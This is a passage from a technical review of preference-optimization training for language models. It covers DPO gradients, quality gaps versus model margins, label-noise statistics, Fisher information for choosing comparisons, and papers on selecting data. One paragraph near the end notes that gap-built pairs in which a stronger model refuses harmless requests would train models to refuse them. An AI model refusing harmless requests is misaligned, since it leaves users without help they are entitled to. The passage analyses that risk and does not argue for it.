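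On a test of following checkable instructions, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.15 when trained with Bounded-DPO, 26.46 with DPO-Positive and 25.25 with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.28 with Bounded-DPO and 72.73 with DPO. On school mathematics, the small model scored 29.95% with Bounded-DPO and 27.45% with DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

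They attribute the dominance of the rejected response to the logarithm. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected probability as to the same change in the chosen one. But DPO gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, and training changes probabilities only indirectly, through token scores. The larger gradients that Yuan and colleagues observed for rejected responses seem a more direct explanation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

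Removing the rejected response altogether would be a mistake. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) split DPO's gradient into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. They measured how each part affected the probability of the trained model's eventual answers at each stage of training. On new prompts from the training dataset, the chosen part accounted for most of the increase. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen part at first made the eventual answers more probable and the rejected part made them less probable, but these effects later reversed. Dropping the rejected part early in training still lowered the model's win rate, as did dropping the chosen part late. Wang and colleagues then gradually shifted the emphasis from chosen to rejected responses during training,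 which beat standard DPO on all the models they tested.

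## Pairs that are hard to label and pairs that are hard for the model

In contrastive learning, one similarity score often governs both a negative's gradient weight and its chance of being a hidden match.

The chance that a preference pair is mislabeled depends on the quality gap between its two responses, while its weight in the DPO loss depends on the model margin. A pair can therefore be hard to label but easy for the model, or the reverse, as these invented examples show.

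| | Small model margin (hard for the model) | Large model margin (easy for the model) |
|---|---|---|
| **Small quality gap (hard to label)** | Two friendly replies to "Shall we play a word game?", worded slightly differently | Two equally useful packing lists, one with bullet points, after training in which most chosen responses had bullet points |
| **Large quality gap (easy to label)** | Two fluent answers that convert an oven temperature of 180°C, one giving 356°F and the other 256°F | A clear explanation of why the sky is blue and a string of random words |

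With DPO, pairs can reach the right-hand column only during training, because every margin starts at zero.

The oven pair combines a reliable label with a large gradient weight. Anyone with a calculator can tell which answer is right, but a model that has mostly learned to write fluently may barely favour it. A labeller who skips the arithmetic would have to guess, so the pair is easy to label only for someone who does the calculation. The pair also risks displacement because the two answers share almost every word.

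### The expected push on a pair

Suppose answer a is better than answer b by a quality gap g, and let m be the model margin in favour of a. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a new label names a as the chosen response with probability σ(g), and the DPO gradient then raises the margin with weight σ(−m). With probability σ(−g), the label names b, and the gradient lowers the margin with weight σ(m). On average, the push towards a is

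σ(g)·σ(−m) − σ(−g)·σ(m)

Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the product σ(g)·σ(m) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves

expected push = σ(g) − σ(m)

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression in a proof about how fast DPO converges. The table gives some values.

| Quality gap | Push at margin 0 | Push at margin 1 | Push at margin 3 |
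|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Early in training, pairs with wide gaps push the margin up the most. At a margin of zero, a pair with a gap of 3 pushes about nine times as hard as one with a gap of 0.2, though widening the gap further to 5 adds very little. The push falls to zero when the margin reaches the gap, however wide the gap is. At a margin of 3, the pair with a gap of 3 no longer pushes, while the pair with a gap of 5 still pushes slightly. Once the margin exceeds the gap, the push is negative, and new labels would on average reduce the margin.

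This is compatible with the equal weights that DPO gives all pairs at the start, because more of the labels cancel out when the gap in ratings is narrow. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that these weights do not depend on the gap. Suppose 100 people label a pair with a gap of 0.2. About 55 labels push one way and 45 the other, each with a weight of one half, so the net push is 5 out of a possible 50. With a gap of 3, the split is about 95 to 5 and the net push is 45. If each pair has only one label, the cancelling happens between similar pairs.

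If the better response is always labeled as chosen, no opposing labels offset the push to widen the margin. Ordinary DPO uses the direction of a preference but not its strength, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. With such labels, the push is σ(−m) whatever the quality gap between the responses, and it shrinks as the margin m grows but never reverses. Nothing in the loss stops the margin at the size of the gap. A reward model that always picks its higher-scoring answer produces labels of this kind, and a designer who always takes the chosen response from the stronger model mostly does too.

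A claim that wide gaps produce tiny gradients therefore needs a further assumption, which *PairIT* (2026), a paper on molecule design, states explicitly. The paper derives an upper bound on the DPO gradient that shrinks exponentially with the gap in a molecular property, provided that the model margin grows at least in proportion to that gap. This assumption cannot hold at the first training step, but it becomes plausible later if the model learns wide-gap pairs first.

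The penalty strength β affects how far the model must move before a pair has little further effect on training. A margin of 3 requires a difference of 30 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1 and 300 when β is 0.01. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds roughly this 1/β pattern once the learning rate is adjusted for β. When β is very small, though, the updates are so weak that training ends before the model moves that far.

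### Alignment potential

Some published methods keep the pairs with the widest gap between reward-model scores. Others keep the pairs with the smallest model margin, as *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) does. Huang and colleagues show that these two rules can rank the same pair in opposite ways. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The chosen response answers "false" and explains that Tabasco is a brand, while the rejected response is just the digit 1, meaning "true". The reward gap is 6.9 and the model margin 6.3, so the first rule keeps the pair and the second discards it. For two similar replies to an invitation to play a sentence game, the reward gap is 0.7 and the margin 0.8, and the verdicts are reversed. (Some readers would side with the rejected answer about Tabasco, so a wide reward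 gap does not guarantee a wide quality gap.)

Huang and colleagues combine the two quantities into the *alignment potential*:

| R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r) | − | r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r) |

Here R is the reward model's score, r̂ is the language model's implicit reward, and the bars denote absolute values. In theory, a fully trained model's margin equals the reward gap, so the difference estimates how much the model still has to learn from the pair. The Tabasco pair scores 0.6 and the game pair −0.1, both below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the rule would discard them.

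Alignment potential resembles the expected push without the sigmoids, and omitting them can make a large difference. A pair with a gap of 3 and a margin of 0 has the same potential as one with a gap of 8 and a margin of 5, but the expected push is 0.45 for the first pair and 0.006 for the second.

The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In another example, the prompt gives a film plot, asks what Zulu soldiers are called and requests "No answer" if the plot doesn't include the term. It doesn't, but the reward model preferred the answer "Impis" by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct response by 5.5. The pair scores 0.7 with absolute values. Without them it would score 11.7, nearly seven times that version's average. But absolute values also lower the scores of pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong, which may be the pairs it most needs to train on. When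 Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 1,000 pairs from the top tenth under each version, it agreed with the labels more often for the version with absolute values.

Since DPO margins are all zero before training, they measured the model margin with the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and uses a response's average log-probability per token. Their margin therefore shows which response is more probable per token under the starting model, not the effect of preference training. They rescaled both terms and multiplied the model term by a weight α, with five candidate values from 0.25 to 5.

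In the first test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on the top 40% of a preference dataset, about 24,000 pairs. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a system's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. On this measure, selecting pairs by alignment potential beat selecting a random 40% by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Alignment potential also beat selection by either margin alone. That comparison somewhat favours the combined measure, because a very small α reproduces the ranking by reward gap and a very large α reproduces the ranking by model margin. If they tuned α on the results, the combined measure had more chances to score well than either margin alone.

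A second test used pairs the models generated themselves. Each model first trained on pairs from 10,000 prompts, then on these plus 10,000 more. The extra pairs came either from ordinary prompts or from prompts the model had rewritten to be more complex, with the best 10,000 selected by reward gap or by alignment potential. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard (%).

| Model and loss | First pairs only | Plus ordinary pairs | Plus widest reward gaps | Plus highest alignment potential |
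|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 23.6 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| Llama, SimPO | 24.2 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemma, DPO | 46.0 | 56.4 | 56.0 | 56.6 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 45.2 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 60.9 |

With DPO, selecting pairs by alignment potential did barely better than adding ordinary pairs. With SimPO, it did 6 or 7 points better, but part of that gain must come from the rewritten prompts, since selecting by reward gap also did well. One possible reason for the difference between DPO and SimPO is that SimPO trains on the measured margin, while DPO trains on a different one.

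Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest difference between gap and margin takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's score separately and that the step size grows where the sigmoid is flat, which removes the distortion in the example with a gap of 8. Neither assumption describes the training of a real language model very well. In a simulation with ten possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1, where the sigmoid is nearly straight, random choice needed about six times as many steps as choosing the pair with the largest difference.

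### A second opinion on the label

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also combine a reward model's gap with an implicit margin, but they favour pairs on which both are large. They argue that label noise shrinks the estimated gap. Suppose a pair has a gap of 3, so the better response should win 95% of the time. If a tenth of the labels flip at random, the win rate falls to 86%, and the best estimate of the gap shrinks to about 1.8. Selecting pairs with large gaps counteracts this shrinkage, because noise is less likely to reverse a clear preference.

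The implicit margins came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs before the main model was trained. Each margin was calculated from the smaller run's probabilities before and after DPO. These margins correlated strongly with those of a 1-billion-parameter model, but only weakly with the reward model's gaps. Many pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative reward gap, meaning the reward model gave a much higher score to the response labelled as rejected.

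They turn each margin into a rough probability that the label is right. Margins at or below −2 become 0, margins at or above an upper limit become 1, and the rest fall on a straight line between. Two probabilities p₁ and p₂ then combine as

p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

With an upper limit of 8, two margins of 5 give probabilities of 0.7 each, which combine to 0.84. Margins of 7 and 0 give 0.9 and 0.2, which combine to 0.69. The formula therefore gives a higher value to moderate support from both sources than to strong support from only one. It assumes the two sources make independent errors.

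The next table gives win rates (%), as judged by GPT-4, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The datasets are, in order, summaries of Reddit posts, dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback.

| Pairs used | Summaries | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Reward gap: most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
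| Reward gap: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward gap: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Both combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Choosing the pairs with the widest reward gaps did slightly worse than random choice on the dialogues, and choosing those with the largest implicit margins did much worse on the summaries. Combining the two measures gave results at or near the top on all three datasets. With 8-billion-parameter models and 6,000 pairs, the combination's lead over the better single measure was smaller, between 0.2 and 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, so its main benefit seems to be avoiding bad failures.

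The pairs with the most negative margins did the most damage, yet the training loss fell as quickly on them as on the pairs with the most positive margins. A pair whose label contradicts the model can therefore be quick to learn. The loss stayed higher on pairs with margins near zero, as expected if their labels are nearly random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69 at a quality gap of 0 and 0.19 at a gap of 3.

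Huang and colleagues prefer small implicit margins and Deng and colleagues prefer large ones, but the two margins measure different things. The first is based on the probabilities the starting model already assigns to the responses. The second comes from a separate small model trained on some of the same labels, so it is more like another estimate of quality. The main model's own DPO margin is still zero on every selected pair, so it has much to learn from them. Both methods also avoid pairs on which the implicit reward strongly contradicts the label.

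With a lower β, models kept learning from the selected pairs for longer. At a β of 0.01, Deng and colleagues matched the results of training on a full dataset by using a selected subset one twentieth the size. In other runs at that setting, however, models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points.

Whether a pair is useful can also depend on the model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the influence of each of 5,000 training pairs by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. They split the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking new pairs. The highest third led to overfitting, in which a few margins grew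 very large while many others shrank. Only the middle third steadily improved both the loss and the average margin.

Influence tended to rise with the implicit margin (the correlation was 0.67 for one model), although the DPO weight falls as the margin grows. Pairs that the model already ranked as labeled thus often pushed it in a direction that helped on other pairs, while a low or negative margin may have indicated a doubtful label. The model's margin alone cannot distinguish a correctly labeled pair that the model has yet to learn from a mislabeled pair that it ranks correctly. An outside estimate of the quality gap can help to separate them.

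### Hard prompts

A prompt can also be hard, regardless of the gap or margin of the pairs built from it. A model might write ten poor proofs of a theorem or ten excellent thank-you notes, and quality could vary widely within either set. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten sampled answers, with a lower average meaning a harder prompt. They cite work by Gao and colleagues on difficult preference examples, but they measure only the difficulty of prompts.

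They ranked about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled five answers to each, and paired the best with the worst. They then trained some models on the hardest quarter of the prompts and others on the same number of easier prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. The win rates for easier prompts are averages over three random draws.

| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
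|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts still helped every model, but they helped the two weaker starting models less than easy prompts did. For Llama 3.1, the difference almost disappeared. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to that model's greater capability, though three models are weak evidence of a trend.

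Improving the chosen responses for the hardest prompts didn't raise Tülu's score, although weak chosen responses seem an obvious explanation, since the best of five poor answers may still be poor. Choosing the best of 20 answers for the hardest fifth of prompts gave a score of 33.6, slightly below the 34.4 for the full dataset. Taking the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter model made no difference for the hardest fifth and lowered the score to 26.1 for the hardest two fifths. Both changes probably also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the results don't separate the effect of better chosen responses from that of a wider gap.

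Removing hard prompts worked better. Removing the hardest 30% raised Tülu's score from 34.4 to 36.9, and removing the hardest 50% raised Mistral's from 29.2 to 31.0. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 to choose what share of prompts to remove. They compared several shares on AlpacaEval 2 for Tülu, so its gain may be overstated. On Arena-Hard, the gains were only 0.6 and 0.5 points.

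Average rewards are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would make that prompt look easier without changing the reward model's loss. Xiao and colleagues found that two differently trained reward models ranked the prompts similarly, which makes arbitrary shifts less of a worry. The ranking also partly carried over between language models, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between Tülu and Llama.

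## Label errors, information and human effort at each quality gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with quality gap Δ gets a wrong label with probability σ(−Δ). Two independent labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability σ(Δ)² + σ(−Δ)².

Collecting more labels helps only slowly when two options are nearly tied. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for how many judgments it takes to find out which of two language models people prefer. If δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%, about 2.63/δ² judgments give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same arithmetic applies when many people judge a single pair of responses.

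| Quality gap | Wrong labels | Two labellers agree | Judgments needed to settle the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 50% | about 1,060 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53% | 175 |
| 1 | 27% | 61% | 49 |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 18 |
| 3 | 5% | 91% | under 15 |
| 4 | 2% | 96% | under 15 |

Preference datasets rarely have more than five labels per pair. Taking the majority of three labels cuts the error rate from 12% to 4% at a quality gap of 2, but only from 38% to 32% at a gap of 0.5.

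### Agreement among human labellers

In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), annotators comparing the outputs of two models agreed about 70% of the time. If every pair had the same gap, that rate would imply a gap of about 1.5 and a wrong label on 18% of pairs, but real collections mix wide and narrow gaps.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two datasets in which several people labelled each pair. Agreement, measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators had diverging preferences on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

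The newer *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looks far more reliable, with a weighted kappa of 0.890, but this was calculated after the annotations had been filtered for agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected more than 40,000 comparisons, each rated by three to five annotators on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Before calculating kappa, they kept only the three annotations that agreed most on each pair, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points. The result therefore gives little indication of how often two people agree on an unfiltered pair. The weighting also reduces the effect of disagreements near the middle of the scale. Ratings of −1 and 1 favor different responses, but they count at most a ninth as much as a disagreement between −3 and 3.

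Figures broken down by strength of preference are harder to find than overall figures. The best-known come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models. Annotators chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was. Meta then measured how often its reward models picked the same response.

| Annotator's rating | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
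| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These figures reflect both the annotators' errors and the reward models' errors. If the two kinds of error were independent, the share of correct labels would be at least as high as the models' accuracy. On that assumption, "significantly better" corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of at least 1.4 for helpfulness and 2.8 for safety, and the lowest rating corresponds to a gap of at least 0.2 for both. *Llama 2* also reports that human annotators agreed more often on distinct pairs, but gives no rates with that remark.

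A rating may not mean the same thing in two datasets, or even in two parts of one dataset. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the general, science and coding ratings cluster around −2 and 2, while the multilingual ratings cluster around 0. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained annotators to give stronger or more hedged judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced smaller differences between responses. A reward model trained on the roughly 8,000 multilingual pairs scored higher on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, than one trained on about 32,000 of the other pairs (82.4% against 79.9%), but lower on a second test, JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%). The two training sets also differed in language, annotators and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the quality gap.

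The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a given gap Δ produces the same error rate on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* starts from a version in which the better response wins with probability σ(Δ/s), where s is the prompt's noise level. If s is 2 because the request is unclear, a gap of 2 produces 27% wrong labels, compared with 12% when s is 1. Binary labels alone can't distinguish a noisy prompt from a narrow gap, because both push the win rate towards 50%.

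Some label errors are systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that annotators' inconsistency is biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out in the majority vote. When errors are biased in one direction, collecting more labels from the same annotators makes a wrong answer look more certain.

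### The time a comparison takes

Close pairs should take longer to judge, but there seems to be little published evidence on how much longer. The most useful timings come from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. Marking the good and bad passages as well raised this to only 455 seconds, perhaps because annotators already had to read closely and work out their reasons. These are rough estimates of the time per comparison, and because neither separates close pairs from obvious ones, they don't show how much longer close pairs take.

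### How much one label reveals

A label that anybody could have predicted can add little information even if it is reliable, while an unreliable label can still be useful. *Fisher information* accounts for both effects because it measures how precisely an observation can be expected to determine unknown parameters.

Suppose a reward model describes each response by a list of numerical features and calculates its quality as a weighted sum of them, with weights w. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features, so that the quality gap Δ is w·z. Let h be 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

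h · log σ(Δ) + (1 − h) · log σ(−Δ)

and its slope with respect to the weights is (h − σ(Δ))·z. The Fisher information is the average of this slope multiplied by its own transpose. Since h − σ(Δ) has variance σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), one comparison contributes

I = σ(Δ) · σ(−Δ) · z zᵀ

The factor σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) is largest when the two responses are equally likely to win, while z zᵀ is largest when their features are very different. So whether near ties are the best pairs to label depends on how z changes with the gap.

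If z has the same length for every pair, a label gives the most information when the quality gap is zero. For example, when a brief answer and a detailed one are about equally good, readers' choices between them show how people trade brevity against detail. A pair with a wide gap would show this much less clearly. Two nearly identical answers also have a gap near zero, but the label gives almost no information because z is close to zero too.

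If z instead grows in proportion to Δ, the information follows Δ²σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). This would happen if the responses differed only in one feature, such as the number of factual errors, and a wider gap just meant more errors. For positive Δ, the information peaks where Δ·tanh(Δ/2) = 2, at about Δ = 2.4. At that gap, the better response wins about 92% of the time.

| Quality gap | Better response wins | Information, z of fixed length | Information, z grows with the gap | The same with 5% slips |
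|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

If the true weight on the single feature is 1, estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 230 comparisons at a gap of 2.4, 1,700 at a gap of 0.5 and 1,100 at a gap of 6. At 419 seconds per comparison, the labelling would take 27 hours at a gap of 2.4 and almost 200 hours at 0.5. Any gap from 1.5 to 3.5 still gives at least three quarters of the maximum information per comparison.

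This is the clearest support so far for premise 4, that intermediate gaps are best. The expected push on a pair, by contrast, keeps rising with the gap. A nearly certain label still pushes the model in the right direction, but it gives little information about how large the weights should be.

The last column allows for *slips*, in which a labeller misreads the question or clicks the wrong button. If slips reverse 5% of labels at random, the first response wins with probability P = 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ), and the information becomes

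Δ² · [0.9 · σ(Δ) · σ(−Δ)]² / ( P · (1 − P) )

Labeling slips move the peak down to a gap of about 2.0. They affect wide gaps most, because estimating the size of a wide gap depends on the rare cases where the worse response wins. At a gap of 4, the worse response should win 1.8% of the time. With slips it wins 6.6% of the time, and most of those wins are mistakes.

Labelling time, by contrast, favours wider gaps, because close pairs take longer to judge. Suppose a pair with gap Δ takes 3 + 6·exp(−Δ) minutes to label, which is nine minutes for an exact tie and about three for an obvious pair. Information per hour then peaks at a gap of about 2.7 instead of 2.4, or about 2.2 with the slips included. Even when z has a fixed length, the best gap rises from 0 to about 0.9. These times are invented, but any labelling time that falls as the gap widens has a similar effect.

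This reasoning assumes that labels are noisy. If a fact-checker always identified the better answer, close pairs would become more valuable, because each label would rule out every set of weights that puts the two answers in the wrong order, and few plausible sets do that for a wide-gap pair. Similarly, reliable class labels made the hardest negatives useful in contrastive learning.

### Active selection of comparisons

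*Active learning* uses the current model to decide which examples people should label next. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the information formula this way. Its method takes a reward model's last-layer features, estimates each pair's win probability and adds up the information matrices of the pairs in a possible batch. It looks for the batch whose total matrix has the largest determinant, a classical criterion called *D-optimality*. The determinant is zero if all the pairs differ only in the same feature, so the criterion favors varied pairs as well as uncertain ones.

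The tests of D-optimal selection used answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the program chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, and an existing reward model labeled them. The rival rules included choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted difference between answers and choosing those with the largest. D-optimal selection led to more accurate rankings of new answers than the rivals did, and its results varied less from run to run.

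Shen and colleagues conclude that good comparisons have "moderate reward differences", and they compare a wide gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Their experiment supports combining uncertainty with variety, but it does not show which gap is best when variety is held constant. All the methods improved when they could also compare answers to different prompts, and choosing near ties improved the most. One possible reason is that answers to different prompts have very different features, so a near tie is less likely to be a pair of near copies. Because a reward model supplied the labels, the experiment also does not measure the extra time people need to label close pairs.

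The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this use of Fisher information as a principled replacement for rules of thumb. A related method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) picks the comparison whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a language model judge's errors may cancel out over ordinary pairs but not over pairs chosen by active selection. For example, a judge might overrate long answers on coding prompts and underrate them on medical ones. If the selection program rates the coding prompts as more informative and chooses mostly those, the reward model will learn to favour length.

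### Estimation error as an argument for wide gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, make a stronger case for wide gaps, based on the fact that most pairs have only one label. Let m be the reward model's score difference in favour of the response labelled as better, and p the probability that a fresh label would agree. With many labels, the average loss would be

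−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

With one label, the loss is −log σ(m), as if p were 1. This differs from the loss computed with the actual p by (1 − p)·|m|. Collecting enough labels to estimate p directly would be expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that, for an evenly matched pair, it takes 97 labels to estimate p to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

They express the average squared difference between the two losses as

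[ variance of p + (1 − average of p)² ] · average of m²

The bracket shrinks when p is high and varies little from pair to pair, so they recommend pairs with large and consistent differences.

This formula multiplies two averages as if p and m² were unrelated, but in their model p equals σ(m). With that dependence included, the squared error on one pair is (m·σ(−m))², which is zero at a tie, peaks near m = 1.3 and then falls. A tied pair adds no error to the loss because the loss is log 2 whichever response wins. The argument works better for gradients, which are what training uses. The slopes of the two losses with respect to m differ by 1 − p, which is 0.5 at a tie and about 0.05 at a gap of 3. The average square of 1 − p is the bracket in their formula, so their recommendation follows if the aim is to reduce errors in the gradient.

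To apply it, they trained an initial reward model on all the data, calculated the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest differences. These differences are the model's margins on its own training data, so they aren't an independent measure of the quality gap. Because the filter ignores the sign of the difference, it can also keep pairs where the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one.

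The score difference seems to track reliability. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs twelve times each. It gave the same verdict every time on more than half of the pairs in the top fifth by score difference, and on less than 40% in the bottom fifth. Its agreement with the original human labels also rose with the difference, reaching 83% in the top fifth. GPT-4's consistency is weaker evidence than agreement among people would be, however, because its twelve answers are not independent.

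They then trained language models to be helpful and harmless using different subsets of the data. The table lists how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to the chosen responses in the test data. The figures in brackets are the share of pairs kept.

| Model and training method | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
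| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Filtering beat both the full dataset and random subsets in all four cases. The results show only the best of several subset sizes, which favours subsets over the full dataset. Random subsets had the same advantage, however, and did worse than filtered ones. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest differences, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

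Reward models trained on filtered data were no more accurate on test pairs than those trained on random subsets. Their "calibrated accuracy" was higher, but this is the average of σ(m), the accuracy a reward model predicts for itself, which rises as the model becomes more confident. The better language models are therefore stronger evidence for filtering. Results generally declined when the filter kept less than about half of the data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to an overly simple picture of people's preferences, but the loss of training data may also have contributed.

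### Wrong labels in gap-built pairs

Pairs can be labeled without human annotators by assuming that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker model's, but the label is wrong whenever the weaker model's answer is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how often one model's answers are preferred to another's, using four models and prompts from several preference datasets. The table shows the estimated win rate of the less preferred model in each pair.

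| Models compared | HelpSteer3 prompts | HH prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 8B and Qwen 0.5B | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 1B | 7% | 10% |
| Llama 8B and Llama 1B | 20% | 30% |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 0.5B | 21% | 18% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 28% | 25% |

The smaller Qwen model, about a fourteenth the size of the larger one, rarely won. Wrong labels are therefore probably rare in the Olmo 3 recipe too, where the size difference is even greater. The smaller Llama model, an eighth the size of the larger one, still won 20% of the time on one set of prompts and 30% on the other. Wrong labels are therefore probably common in Geng and colleagues' pairs, where the larger model has only twice as many parameters. Across families, the larger model can be the worse one. Llama 8B is larger than Qwen 7B, but always labelling its answer as chosen would go against the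 estimated preference on 72% of the HelpSteer3 prompts.

These percentages are approximate rates of wrong labels, because whoever judges the answers also makes errors. If the judge reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, a measured rate of 28% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%. A judge that prefers one model's style could instead overrate that model's bad answers and miss some of the wrong labels.

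In a gap-built pair, the source label is wrong exactly when the weaker model wrote the better answer, whereas a person may mislabel any pair, with a probability that depends on its gap. Suppose the gap in favour of the stronger model is normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The weaker model then writes the better answer on 9% of prompts, by an average of only 0.7. One human label per pair would be wrong about 16% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, so the free source labels would be more accurate than the paid human ones. With a mean gap of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, 37% of the source labels would be wrong.

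A low average error rate can hide a cluster of errors. If the stronger model refuses a certain kind of harmless request and the weaker one answers it, every such pair will have the refusal as the preferred response. Training would then consistently reinforce refusing such requests, even if only 2% of all pairs in the dataset were mislabeled.

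## Experiments that vary the quality gap

If premise 4 is right, results should peak at an intermediate quality gap. The best evidence comes from experiments that train separate models on narrow-gap and wide-gap pairs. Other researchers instead sort pairs by a trained model's margin, and disagree about whether to drop the hardest pairs or keep only those.

### Pairs at seven reward levels

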